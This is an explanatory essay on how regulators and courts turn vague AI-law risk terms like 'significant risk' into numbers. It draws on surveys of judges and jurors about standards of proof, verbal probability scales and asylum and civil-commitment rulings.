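# How regulators and courts put numbers on vague risk standards in AI law

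## How a word such as "significant" becomes a number

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) often apply only above a certain level of risk, at which a system's maker must test it, report on it or keep it off the market. Legislators seldom say exactly what that level is. They describe it with words such as "significant", "serious" or "reasonably foreseeable". These words are the law's risk standard, and regulators, companies and courts later have to decide what they mean for a particular product.

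The European Union's 2024 AI Act puts extra duties on AI systems in sensitive fields such as the administration of justice. A system in one of those fields is exempt from the duties if it "does not pose a significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights (European Commission, *Article 6*). The Act also bans manipulative systems that cause significant harm or are "reasonably likely to cause" it, according to a summary by Germany's network regulator (Bundesnetzagentur, *Prohibited practices*). California's 2025 law on the largest AI models, SB 53, defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" of certain disasters (copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

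None of these phrases comes with a probability, so a company that estimates the yearly chance of harm at 1 in 10,000 cannot tell from the text whether it has met any of them. California's legislators put numbers on severity (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident), but not on how likely the disaster must be.

Defining "significant" does not necessarily settle how much risk is enough. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed defining a "significant risk" as one that is "significant as a result of" a combination of factors, including the harm's severity, probability and duration (quoted in a client note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2023). The definition lists what an official should consider, but it is circular and sets no threshold. The final Act does not include it. A term like this leaves four questions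 open: how probable the harm must be, how severe it must be, what the probability is measured over, and whether someone judges it before or after the event.

### Probability and severity

Engineers and insurers treat risk as having two parts, the probability of a harm and its severity. EU legislators adopted this idea. The AI Act definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page and the general product safety definition in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* entry both describe risk as a "combination" of the two, but neither includes a formula for combining them.

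The commonest formula is expected harm. List every outcome that could occur, multiply the probability of each by its severity, and add up the results:

Expected harm = Σ P(E) × s(E)

where P(E) is the probability of outcome E and s(E) its severity. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people has an expected harm of one death a year. So does a system that is certain to kill one person a year. Few legislators would want to treat the two alike, and Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, call attention to this weakness: an extreme harm with a small enough probability can come out as a minimal risk.

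They also describe two approaches that take probability and severity one at a time. A severity-first regulator sets a threshold for severity and estimates probabilities only for the systems that exceed it. A probability-first regulator sets a threshold for probability and assesses severity only for the systems that exceed that. Starting with probability rules out rare catastrophes before their severity is assessed, while a regulator who starts with severity will consider them but may still decide they are too unlikely to matter. Kolt, in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), would still weigh costs against benefits but give the worst outcomes more weight.

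Severity also needs a unit. Deaths can be counted, and property damage can be measured in money. Privacy is harder to measure, although courts sometimes award a sum for its violation. Gasiola and colleagues cite an EU judgment that awarded €400 to a man whose personal data the European Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad. For harms to freedom of expression or the rule of law, they suggest ranking from lesser to greater without assigning amounts. That is workable, but nobody can meaningfully multiply a rank by a probability, so an authority that ranks harms cannot calculate expected harm and has to use a table or its own judgment instead.

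### What the probability is counted over

A probability means little until one knows its unit of exposure, that is, what it is counted over. Suppose that a chatbot seriously harms someone in 1 of every 10 million conversations, and that its users hold 50 million conversations a day. If every conversation carries the same independent risk, the figures are these:

| Unit of exposure | Chance of at least one harm | Expected number of harms |
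|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 in 10 million | 0.0000001 |
| One user for a year (1,000 conversations) | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| All users for a day | about 99.3% | 5 |
| All users for a year | practically 100% | 1,825 |

All four rows describe the same chatbot. A statute might ban any system whose chance of causing serious harm exceeds 1 in 1,000. The chatbot's risk per conversation is one ten-thousandth of that limit, and its risk per user per year is a tenth of it, but its risk across all users in a single day exceeds it. Gasiola and colleagues similarly distinguish the event that one interaction causes harm from the event that some interaction causes harm during the year, and warn that a company free to choose will pick whichever suits it.

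Each choice has a drawback. A limit per conversation can be met while 1,825 people a year are injured. A limit on the total penalizes popular products, because doubling the number of users doubles the number of harms even if the product is exactly as safe as before. Almost anything that hundreds of millions of people use will hurt somebody. A limit per user per year comes closest to what an individual would want to know, but it relies on an average. In the example, 50 million conversations a day at 1,000 a year per user means 18.25 million users. If all 1,825 harms fall on the most vulnerable 1% of them, each of those 182,500 people faces a yearly chance of 1 in 100, ten times the imagined limit, and the rest face none.

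Real figures show the same split on a smaller scale. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of users active in a given week but 0.01% of messages, a sevenfold difference. With roughly 800 million weekly users, the larger share comes to about 560,000 people a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI calls its estimates rough, and they count people who show signs of distress from any cause, so they don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed.

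### Judging before the event and after it

A company that assesses its system before release has to estimate the probability of harm from tests, which may not produce any cases of a rare harm. Gasiola and colleagues describe how much the estimate then depends on the statistician. One who uses only the observed frequency will report a probability of zero, while a Bayesian, who starts with a prior belief and adjusts it to the data, will report a higher one. A cautious regulator might ask for the upper end of the range of probabilities consistent with the data.

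These answers can differ greatly. Say the company in the example runs 1 million test conversations and sees no harm. The observed rate is zero, but a true rate of 3 in 1 million would still produce that result about 5% of the time, so by the usual statistical convention the test cannot rule that rate out. At 50 million conversations a day, it would mean 150 harms daily. A rule that accepts the observed rate also rewards companies for testing less, since fewer tests turn up fewer harms. Gasiola and colleagues call such manoeuvres "risk hacking".

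After an accident, the court knows that the harm happened and how, and must reconstruct what a careful company would have expected beforehand. Kolt uses the term "black swans" for extreme events that are hard to predict but easy to explain once they have occurred, and people tend to judge an event more predictable when they know its outcome (hindsight bias). A court may therefore see a 1 in 10 million risk as obvious even if it looked negligible in a risk assessment.

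### How dangerous, and how sure

Courts and authorities also use a second kind of probability, the standard of proof, which is how sure they must be of a fact before acting on it. In most US civil cases the standard is the preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. Lawyers usually take this as anything above 50%, though some judges and jurors would not put the figure there.

A court's confidence that a risk exceeds a legal limit is separate from the size of the risk. Suppose a statute bans chatbots whose yearly chance of seriously harming a user exceeds 1 in 1,000. After hearing the experts, a court is 60% sure that a chatbot exceeds that limit. That meets the civil standard of proof, so the ban applies, even though about 999 in 1,000 users will get through the year without serious harm if the true chance is only slightly above the limit.

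In a 1980 case about the chemical benzene, three justices of the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the workplace safety agency had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure "presents a significant risk" to health. The words "more likely than not" describe how strong the agency's evidence had to be, not how likely a worker had to be to fall ill.

Separating the risk threshold from the standard of proof can have an awkward result. Suppose the court thinks there is a 40% chance that the chatbot harms 1 user in 10 each year and a 60% chance that it harms nobody. Averaged over the court's uncertainty, a user's yearly chance of harm is 4%, forty times the limit. The ban still fails, because the court is only 40% sure that the limit has been passed. A legislature worried about poorly understood dangers therefore gains little from a strict risk threshold unless it also considers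 the standard of proof and which side must meet it.

### Rules, standards and four ways of fixing a meaning

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A rule fixes its content in advance, as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour does, while a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves the content to whoever applies it. In California's definition of catastrophic risk, "more than 50 people" is a rule and "foreseeable and material" is a standard.

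Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) gives the classic economic account. Rules take more work to create, because somebody has to find the right content before anyone acts. Standards take more work to use, because each person subject to one must work out what it requires, and a court must do so again afterwards. People are also more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily learn how it applies to their plans. A rule is therefore worth creating when the same question comes up often, while a standard makes sense for rare or unfamiliar situations. AI has features of both cases. A chatbot has millions of conversations a day, which favours a rule, but the harms are new and data is scarce, so a legislature has little to base one on.

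Rules also cover both too much and too little. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it covers a harmless model just above that threshold and excludes a dangerous one just below it. The legislature foresaw that the threshold would become outdated, and from 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update it.

Between a bare adjective and a full numerical rule there is some middle ground. Lawmakers and courts have four main ways of making a vague term usable:

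- A number, such as 50 people or 10^26 operations. Anyone with the facts can check it.
- A checklist. Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a system in a sensitive field can escape the high-risk duties if it meets one of four conditions, for example that it performs only "a narrow procedural task". The conditions describe the system's function and contain no probability.
- A presumption, in which the law draws a conclusion from a stated fact unless the other side disproves it. EU product law gives a "presumption of conformity" to companies that follow certain officially recognised technical standards. Under a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission must ask Europe's standards organisations for documents that would support such a presumption for AI.
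- Case-by-case judgment, where an official or a court weighs the facts of one system and decides.

Who sets the number also varies. A legislature can write it into the statute. A regulator can publish guidance. Article 6 requires the European Commission to do so, and the Commission may also change the four conditions within limits. Technical standards bodies write the documents that presumptions of compliance are based on. Courts decide disputed cases, often after someone has been hurt.

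Companies also do much of this interpretation. Under the AI Act, a provider is broadly the firm that develops a system or sells it under its own name. A provider that considers its system not to be high-risk documents its own assessment and gives it to a national authority on request. In California, developers of the largest models must describe how they define their own thresholds for catastrophic risk if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These firms know their systems best, but they also save money whenever they judge a risk "not significant". A regulator, as Gasiola and colleagues note, may instead lean towards the higher classification to keep a system under scrutiny.

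### What a focus on risk leaves out

Some scholars doubt that risk is the right frame for AI harms. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that lawmakers make a policy choice when they call a harm a "risk". Risk regulation focuses on future harm across whole populations, so it can overlook a grave injury to one person when many others benefit. It usually assumes that people will use the technology and that the task is to fix it. Unlike tort law, which compensates people for injuries, it often provides nothing to those it fails to protect.

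Kaminski's more specific objection to numbers is that risk regulation works best on what officials can measure and tends to overlook harms that are hard to measure. Officials can set a level for a toxic chemical far more easily than they can tell a developer to make a system fair. Kaminski cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to consider terrorist attacks on the ground that nobody could quantify the risk. Numbers can also make policy decisions look like scientific findings. When regulators had to infer the danger of carcinogens in human food from animal experiments, they settled on a conversion factor of one hundred. The figure looked technical, but it reflected the regulators' own reading of uncertain evidence.

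Gasiola and colleagues accept that the choice of method is political but argue that quantification is compatible with fundamental rights. They point out that courts already decide that one right outweighs another, and that a series of such decisions amounts to a ranking. This argument is stronger on severity than on probability, because a ranking can show that one intrusion is worse than another but not how often an intrusion must occur before its risk is "significant".

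Not every kind of risk regulation depends on numbers. Kaminski distinguishes at least four models: the heavily quantitative assessment that US agencies developed between the 1960s and the 1980s; democratic oversight through published impact statements, as in US environmental law; a British approach in which regulators direct their inspections and enforcement to the greatest risks; and risk management inside companies, for which the US standards institute NIST has published a voluntary framework for AI. A numerical limit fits naturally in the first model. In the fourth, the company largely decides how much risk to tolerate.

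## What judges and jurors say when asked to put numbers on standards of proof

Since the late 1960s, researchers have asked American judges and jurors to express standards of proof, such as "beyond a reasonable doubt" in criminal trials, as percentages. None of the three main surveys covered "significant risk", but they are useful for AI law because they show how far trained people agree on a vague phrase when no statute gives them a number. Related experiments show what happens when people are given one.

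### What judges answer

Rita Simon of the University of Illinois wrote to 1,200 state and federal trial judges, and a third replied. She asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely it would have to be that a defendant committed a crime before they would find him guilty. Simon and Mahan (1971), in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, report a mean of 8.9, but of the 347 judges who gave a figure, 106 chose 10, which taken literally would mean acquitting almost everyone, and 108 chose 8 or less. For the civil standard, the preponderance of the evidence, the mean was 6.1, but more than half chose 5.5, the lowest mark on the scale above an even chance.

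Ten years later, McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, surveyed federal judges on a longer list of nine phrases. She sent a questionnaire to every active, senior and retired federal judge, including those on the Supreme Court, and 195 filled it in. It asked how certain a decision-maker must be, from 0 to 100%, to satisfy each phrase. Reasonable doubt averaged 90.3%. "Preponderance of the evidence" averaged 55.3%, although "more probable than not", its usual definition, averaged 52.6%. Ten of the 174 judges who gave a figure for "more probable than not" put it below 50%, even though the phrase means more than 50%. One judge left "reasonable suspicion" blank because he had "never heard of this one". Answers for "probable cause", the test for an arrest or a search warrant, ranged from 10% to 90%, with 78 judges below 50%, 52 at exactly 50% and 36 above.

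*Legal Standards by the Numbers* (*Judicature*, 2016) reports the most recent of the three surveys, which Seltzer, Canan and colleagues conducted at judges' training conferences between 2007 and 2012. They surveyed 124 judges, all but three from state courts, on six standards. Almost everyone present answered, but the judges were a convenience sample. The table gives the averages from all three surveys, with Simon's scale converted to percentages. The last column gives the standard deviation in the *Judicature* survey, which is roughly how far a typical answer lay from the mean.

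| Standard | Simon and Mahan | McCauliff | Seltzer and colleagues | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion (a brief police stop) | not asked | 29.6% | 42.1% | 22.5 |
| Probable cause (arrest or search) | not asked | 44.5% | 49.7% | 16.6 |
| Preponderance of the evidence (most civil cases) | 61% | 55.3% | 54.4% | 5.4 |
| Substantial probability (detention before trial) | not asked | not asked | 55.3% | 17.6 |
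| Clear and convincing evidence (some grave civil cases) | not asked | 75.0% | 73.4% | 10.6 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt (criminal conviction) | 89% | 90.3% | 90.1% | 7.0 |

The averages for reasonable doubt hardly changed in forty years, but the spread of answers across standards is more informative. Judges largely agree on the two standards used to decide most trials, but disagree widely on "reasonable suspicion", "probable cause" and "substantial probability", which they apply on their own before a trial begins. If the answers on "substantial probability" follow a bell curve, about a third of judges would put it either below 38% or above 73%. Judges in the District of Columbia use that standard to help decide whether someone waits for trial in jail. Seltzer and colleagues conclude that the same facts will produce different rulings depending on the judge.

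The type of judge explains almost none of this variation. Eighteen tests compared new judges with experienced ones, elected with appointed, and criminal with civil. Two were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

A likelier explanation is that lawyers already share informal numbers for the standards on which they agree, such as anything over 50% for preponderance. For reasonable doubt, many writers cite the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which implies a threshold of about 90%. Lawyers have no such shared number for probable cause, which the Supreme Court in 2003 called "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". The name is also confusing, because a police officer can have "probable" cause for a belief that is more likely false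 than true. The scale explains part of the pattern too. The judges answered in steps of five points, so anyone who meant "just over half" had to write 55%, and answers near 90% had little room to spread upwards.

"Substantial probability" resembles the wording of AI statutes more than any other phrase on the list. It combines an adjective of size with a word for chance, and it has no agreed number. The numbers respondents gave for it had a standard deviation more than three times that for preponderance.

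### Jurors and the civil standard

Simon and Mahan also questioned 69 people on jury duty in Champaign County, Illinois, and 88 sociology students. Each heard a recording of a murder trial, deliberated in a small group and then answered many of the questions the judges had received. On reasonable doubt the jurors averaged 7.9, a point below the judges. On preponderance they averaged 7.7 and the students 7.6, against the judges' 6.1. (Seltzer and colleagues give the jurors' figure as 7.3, but that is what the jurors thought a jury would require, not what they would require themselves.)

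The jurors made almost no distinction between the civil and criminal standards. Under the law as judges describe it, a plaintiff whose case is 65% likely to be right should win, but 54 of the 69 jurors gave a figure that would make that plaintiff lose. Ralph Winter, a law professor who later became a federal judge, suggested that because of television, jurors had only ever heard of "beyond a reasonable doubt" and applied it to civil cases too.

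The jurors' averages also varied more by crime, even though the law applies one standard to all crimes. The judges' averages ranged only from 8.7 for petty larceny to 9.2 for murder. The jurors' averages were 7.4 for petty larceny and 8.6 for murder, and even higher for manslaughter.

Sixty-nine people from one county is a small sample, and people may not decide as they say they would. *A psychometric approach to decision-making thresholds across legal and societal domains* (Hartsough, Ginther and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger study that avoided the second problem by inferring the threshold from decisions. Each of 5,468 online participants read a one-paragraph story about a legal case or a matter such as medicine, science or finance. The strength of the evidence varied from 20% to 100%. Participants received the criminal instruction, the civil instruction or none, then answered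 yes or no. The researchers defined the threshold as the strength of evidence, as judged by participants, at which half answered yes.

In the legal stories, the threshold was 82.6% under the reasonable doubt instruction and 60.7% under the preponderance instruction. As Simon and Mahan also found, the criminal threshold was below the legal standard and the civil threshold was above it, but the civil error was much smaller than the figures given by Simon and Mahan's jurors implied. With no instruction, the threshold was 55.1%, so the preponderance instruction made people stricter.

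Under the same preponderance instruction, the threshold was 52.2% in the non-legal stories, more than eight points lower than in the legal ones. Some of that gap may come from how the stories were written rather than from the legal setting. In the legal stories, the percentage described how strongly the physical evidence pointed to a person, but the question was whether that person committed the act. A careful reader could accept the percentage and still doubt that the person did it.

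Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson report in *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* that when studies let people mark a range instead of a point, even a single person may accept anything from about 50% to over 90% as a description of reasonable doubt. An average of such answers looks more precise than the answers themselves.

### Giving jurors a number

If jurors misread the words, a court could explain the words better or replace them with figures. Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton compared the two approaches in experiments published in 1985. Mock jurors considered a case under one of three standards: preponderance, clear and convincing evidence, or reasonable doubt. Some received the legal definition of their standard, and others received a figure of 51%, 71% or 91%.

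With the legal definitions, moving from the weakest standard to the strictest did not change verdicts as it should have. The percentages worked as intended, and verdicts for the side with the burden of proof became rarer as the required percentage rose. Kagehiro's *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* (1990), a review of this research, attributes the difference to jurors knowing where 71% falls between 0 and 100 but having to guess what lies above and below "clear and convincing". Kagehiro also reports that instructions combining the legal wording with a figure worked, but this result is less certain because, according to the summary of the 1985 experiments, the combination did not work.

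Other experiments suggest that verbal definitions have some effect. In a 1976 study of 645 students, Norbert Kerr and colleagues found that mock jurors convicted least often when the instructions described reasonable doubt as essentially any doubt. The wordings that courts use tend to differ less than those in the study. In *Vargas v. Keane* (1996), the federal appeals court in New York discussed a small survey of jurors in which the average probability needed to convict ranged from 79.4% to 93.9%, depending on the wording. The court warned that the sample was too small to be conclusive.

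Asking for a probability of guilt may change the verdict. Simon and Mahan had half of their jurors give a verdict before deliberating and the other half estimate the probability of guilt first. In the verdict-first group, 51% voted guilty, compared with 38% in the other group. The students showed a similar drop, from 20% to 9%. The juror groups had only 37 and 32 members, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

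A number in the jury instructions also sets only the threshold. Jurors told to require 71% must still decide whether the evidence amounts to 65% or 75%, and these experiments don't show that they can do that reliably. A statutory risk limit has the same weakness, because someone still has to measure the harm.

### Two courts that used the figures

In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein of the federal court in eastern New York was sentencing a man who had pleaded guilty. Prosecutors said the man belonged to an organised crime family, which would mean a much longer sentence, and Weinstein had to decide what standard of proof that claim must meet. His opinion includes a poll of the district's ten judges. Almost all put preponderance of the evidence at 50% or slightly more. Nine gave figures for reasonable doubt, ranging from 76% to 95%, and the tenth wrote that he could not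 put a number on it. One judge rated "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence at 90% and reasonable doubt, supposedly the stricter test, at 85%.

Weinstein required "clear, unequivocal and convincing" proof, which he put at above 80%, and explained the percentages through the errors they imply. The reasoning takes a few lines of algebra. Let p be the probability that the defendant is guilty, and suppose that convicting an innocent person is k times as bad as freeing a guilty one. The expected cost of convicting is then (1 − p) × k, and the expected cost of acquitting is p × 1. Convicting is the lesser evil when

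p > k / (k + 1)

If the two errors are equally bad, the ratio k is 1 and the threshold is 50%, which is the civil standard. A ratio of 4 gives 80%, Blackstone's 10 gives 91%, and 19 gives 95%. Choosing a percentage therefore means judging how bad one error is relative to the other. In a 2005 case, Weinstein defended quantification for the sake of uniformity but conceded that the figure chosen reflected public policy and was "somewhat arbitrary".

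The figures mattered more in *In re As.H.* (2004), a District of Columbia Court of Appeals decision. Almost a month after several young men robbed a woman at night, she picked out a sixteen-year-old from photographs. Asked how certain she was on a scale of one to ten, she answered "seven or eight", and she stood by that at trial. There was no other evidence against the boy. The trial judge found him guilty, and the Court of Appeals reversed by two votes to one.

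The majority read her answer as a 20% to 30% possibility that he was innocent and used the surveys to argue that this was too high. It cited Simon's results at third hand, through a treatise that quoted a law review article, and attributed them to "judges in Chicago". It inferred that very few judges, if any, would accept 80% as proof beyond a reasonable doubt and that none would accept 70%. Simon and Mahan's published table contradicts this, since 31% of the judges set their threshold at 8 out of 10 or lower, and 8% set it at 7 or lower. The prosecution, by contrast, had mentioned only the third of judges said to be at 80% or 85% and left out everyone higher.

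Judge Michael Farrell, dissenting, called the effort to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". He argued that people who feel equally sure will pick different numbers, and that the same person may pick a different one a moment later. The witness had also called herself "very certain", and she may have thought a nine or ten meant mathematical certainty. If her figure had been five percentage points higher, it would have matched the one given by four of the nine judges in Weinstein's poll. The majority agreed that reasonable doubt has no ready numerical value, but held that a sole witness who is this unsure creates reasonable doubt whatever the exact figure.

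Farrell's argument about the numbers was the stronger one, though the reversal may still have been right. The probability that the defendant is guilty depends not only on the witness's confidence but also on how often such witnesses are mistaken. Here she had seen strangers at night, under stress, and identified one of a different race weeks later. Those facts, which the majority also discussed, are a stronger ground for doubt than the difference between a seven and a nine. The 90% figure came from a survey of opinions and nobody had adopted it as law, yet the court compared the witness's rough self-rating against it as if it were a threshold.

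### Why courts resist numbers

*In re As.H.* is unusual. Hartsough and colleagues note that in most US jurisdictions, judges and lawyers may not explain standards of proof to jurors in percentages, although they use percentages among themselves. Over 90% of the judges in Simon's survey opposed having jurors estimate probabilities and letting the court derive the verdict from the estimates. Most of the jurors and students also opposed this, by smaller margins.

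Some objections to using numbers concern belief. The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore wrote that nobody had found a way to measure how intensely a person believes something. Several judges who wrote to McCauliff instead of completing her form objected on similar grounds, saying that proof is a matter of quality and that percentages are mechanical and not how judges think. Even Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge well known for applying economics to law, wrote in a 1988 opinion that numerical probabilities help investors, gamblers and scientists but are unlikely to help a jury.

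Laurence Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), the best-known critique, adds the moral objection that it may be wrong to convict a person while telling oneself that a 1 in 20 chance of error is acceptable. Tribe also feared that numbers would crowd out evidence that is harder to quantify, and that jurors given an official margin of error would convict on weaker evidence.

There is also a less principled motive for keeping standards of proof vague. In a 1954 case about a taxi company, the jury came back to ask whether it should apply the "beyond the shadow of a doubt" standard, which had no place in a civil trial. The appeal judge, Jerome Frank, upheld the instructions anyway. He doubted that any wording could do better and suggested that lawyers would miss the ambiguity if it were removed. McCauliff replies that such instructions serve the courts that review verdicts better than the jurors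 who must reach them. Jurors have long complained about them. When researchers in the 1930s asked 681 jurors which legal propositions were hardest to understand, "preponderance of evidence" received the most votes, 232.

People who favor putting numbers on standards of proof argue mainly from equal treatment. Harry Saunders argued in 2005 that two juries can hear identical evidence and reach opposite verdicts only because they interpret the standard differently, which he considered a breach of the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. He trained 130 business professionals in probability and then surveyed them, and their figures for reasonable doubt still ranged from 50% to 99.9%. His argument is persuasive about the problem but weaker on the solution, since two juries given the same threshold can still weigh the same witness differently.

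Wigmore's objection concerns the strength of belief, so it does not carry over well to risk standards. A limit of 1 injured user in 1,000 describes events, which an authority can count or estimate. Tribe's moral objection applies fully, because a legislature that writes such a limit announces how many injuries it will tolerate. Legislators may prefer the word "significant" partly for this reason.

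### "Very likely" and other everyday words

Statutes also borrow ordinary words such as "likely", which psychologists have studied far more than legal terms. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, uses a fixed set of phrases in its reports, each standing for a range of probabilities. "Very likely" means above 90%, but when David Budescu and colleagues asked 556 Americans in a 2012 study what the phrase conveyed, the answers came to between 65% and 75%, according to Seltzer and colleagues.

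Readers err in the opposite direction at the bottom of the scale. The European Food Safety Authority, an EU regulator that uses a similar scale, reviewed the research in its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* and found that people overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones. Overestimating low probabilities matters more for risk law than misreading "very likely", because most dangers that safety statutes address are improbable for any one person. Someone who hears "very unlikely" and pictures a sizeable chance cannot usefully discuss a risk of 1 in 10,000.

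Publishing a conversion table helps only a little. The IPCC has long printed one, but where many readers never see it. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a later study of 10,000 people in 24 countries found that 27% read the phrases as the IPCC intended, rising to 40% when they saw the numbers. EFSA found agreement across the literature that words alone can cause serious misunderstanding. Budescu's research suggests printing the figure beside the phrase throughout the text, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). N. H. Ravindranath, an IPCC author, saw no need for a change. He told Verma, Howgego and Padma of the news site SciDev.Net that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing terms and raised no serious objection.

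Translation widens the gap between what a probability phrase is meant to convey and how readers interpret it. *Lost in translation*, a 2013 comparison of British and Chinese readers, found that British interpretations differed somewhat from the IPCC's meanings. Chinese interpretations differed much more, and varied more from reader to reader. This matters for the EU AI Act, which has to mean the same thing in 24 official languages.

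Jon Merz and two colleagues collected 55 court opinions from 1951 to 1989 on whether doctors had properly warned their patients of medical risks, choosing cases in which the record contained both a verbal description of a risk and a figure for it. Some of the terms covered widely different probabilities, according to Seltzer and colleagues. These cases are closer to the wording of AI law than any survey of reasonable doubt, because the terms described the chance of an injury.

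Organisations that assign numbers to probability words do not all assign the same ones. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that "likely" begins at 66% for the IPCC and the European Food Safety Authority but at 60% for NATO. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the US intelligence agencies' scale on 924 people. That scale defines "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%, which includes an event with a 15% chance, but the IPCC's definition of the same term does not.

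## How courts read "likely" when the feared harm is grave

The IPCC gives "likely" the same range of probabilities whether the event is a wet summer or a famine. Judges and jurors predicting grave harm to a person are less consistent. In US asylum cases, a one-in-ten chance of persecution can qualify an applicant for protection. In hearings on whether to detain sexual offenders after their prison sentences, many jurors have called a 1% chance of a new crime "likely".

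### One chance in ten

US immigration law offers two protections to people who fear persecution abroad. Under the Refugee Act of 1980, the government may grant asylum to someone with a "well-founded fear of persecution" because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership in a particular social group. A separate provision, called withholding, forbids deporting people to a country where their "life or freedom would be threatened" for one of those reasons. Neither provision gives a percentage. In 1984 the Supreme Court read "would be threatened" to mean that persecution must be more likely than not, and the government argued that asylum applicants had to meet the same test.

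The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three in *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987). The applicant was a Nicaraguan who had not been politically active. Her brother had been tortured and imprisoned for his politics, and she expected the Sandinistas to interrogate her about him. An immigration judge had applied the more-likely-than-not test to both her claims and refused them.

Justice John Paul Stevens's opinion relies mainly on the wording. "Would" requires a prediction, while "fear" is partly a state of mind, and people can have good reason to fear something that will probably not happen. Stevens borrowed an example from the refugee scholar Atle Grahl-Madsen, in which a government kills every tenth adult man or sends him to a remote labour camp. Anyone who escapes from that country plainly has a well-founded fear of going back. Congress had also taken the phrase "well-founded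 fear" from a United Nations treaty whose drafters required only "good reason" to fear persecution, and it had declined to adopt a Senate bill that would have limited asylum to people who also met the stricter test. Stevens wrote that the treaty's definition left "simply no room" for concluding that someone with a 10% chance of being shot or tortured has no well-founded fear.

The government found it odd that asylum, which can lead to permanent residence, should be easier to qualify for than withholding, which only prevents deportation to the dangerous country. Stevens replied that meeting the asylum test only makes a person eligible, and officials may still refuse asylum. With a few exceptions, they may not refuse withholding to someone who meets its stricter test.

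The gravity of the harm cannot explain the lower figure by itself, because an applicant fears the same persecution under both provisions, yet one requires a probability above 50% and the other perhaps 10%. Stevens decides the case on the wording and the history, and adds only near the end that deportation is a harsh measure and especially dangerous for someone who claims to face death or persecution. Congress had chosen a word that allows a lower probability and attached it to a benefit that officials could still deny.

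The Court also did not adopt 10% as a threshold. It suggested "a reasonable possibility" as a moderate reading and left the details to later cases. Lower courts have continued to use the figure anyway. In 2006 the federal appeals court in New York wrote that "a ten percent likelihood of persecution could suffice", a passage quoted in *The Exception that Disproves the Rule* on Cyrus Mehta's immigration law blog. The post adds that nobody can ordinarily quantify the chance of persecution with statistical certainty.

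In *Lopez Alfaro v. Blanche* (2026), a non-precedential ruling, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reviewed an immigration judge's use of statistics to decide whether persecution was likely. Officials had refused a gay man from El Salvador asylum as a matter of discretion, largely because of his criminal record, so he needed withholding of removal, which required him to show that persecution was more likely than not. The immigration judge compared 692 documented cases of violence against LGBTQ people between 2015 and 2019 with a population of over six million, and found that the number "falls far short" of making persecution likely. Two of the three appeal judges sent the case back, holding that the test was the man's own chance of persecution, not the share of Salvadorans at risk. The immigration judge's reasoning would have required three million documented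 cases. The dissenting judge thought the immigration judge had used the count only as background, and had allowed for unreported crimes and for the fact that most Salvadorans are not LGBTQ.

The appeal judges disagreed about which group to use when calculating the probability. Across the whole population, 692 cases over five years is about 1 in 9,000 people. If 3% of Salvadorans were LGBTQ, the rate among them would be about 1 in 260. Neither figure is much use for estimating the risk to a man who is engaged to a transgender woman and whose family has ties to a church whose members had publicly beaten gay men.

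The Supreme Court has roughly settled how probable persecution must be, but courts now have less say over whether the harm is grave enough to count as persecution. In *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi*, the subject of *SCOTUS sets high bar for overturning ‘persecution’ ruling* (2026), the Court unanimously told appeals courts to defer to the immigration authorities on whether an applicant's experiences amount to "persecution". According to Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases, a court may overturn that finding only if no reasonable decision-maker could have reached it.

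### "Likely to reoffend" in different states

Twenty US states, the District of Columbia and the federal government allow courts to commit some sexual offenders to state control indefinitely after their sentences end. The person must have a history of sexual offending and a mental abnormality, and must be likely to offend again. Knighton, Murrie and colleagues (2014), in *How Likely Is “Likely To Reoffend” in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?*, reviewed the statutes and court decisions and found four approaches to "likely":

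| Meaning of "likely" | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| More likely than not | Florida, Iowa, Missouri, Nebraska, Washington, Wisconsin |
| Highly likely, or a similar phrase | Arizona, Illinois, Minnesota, New Jersey, New York (one county) |
| Courts reject a percentage | California, Kansas, Massachusetts, North Dakota, Virginia, federal system |
| No definition | District of Columbia, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Tennessee, Texas |

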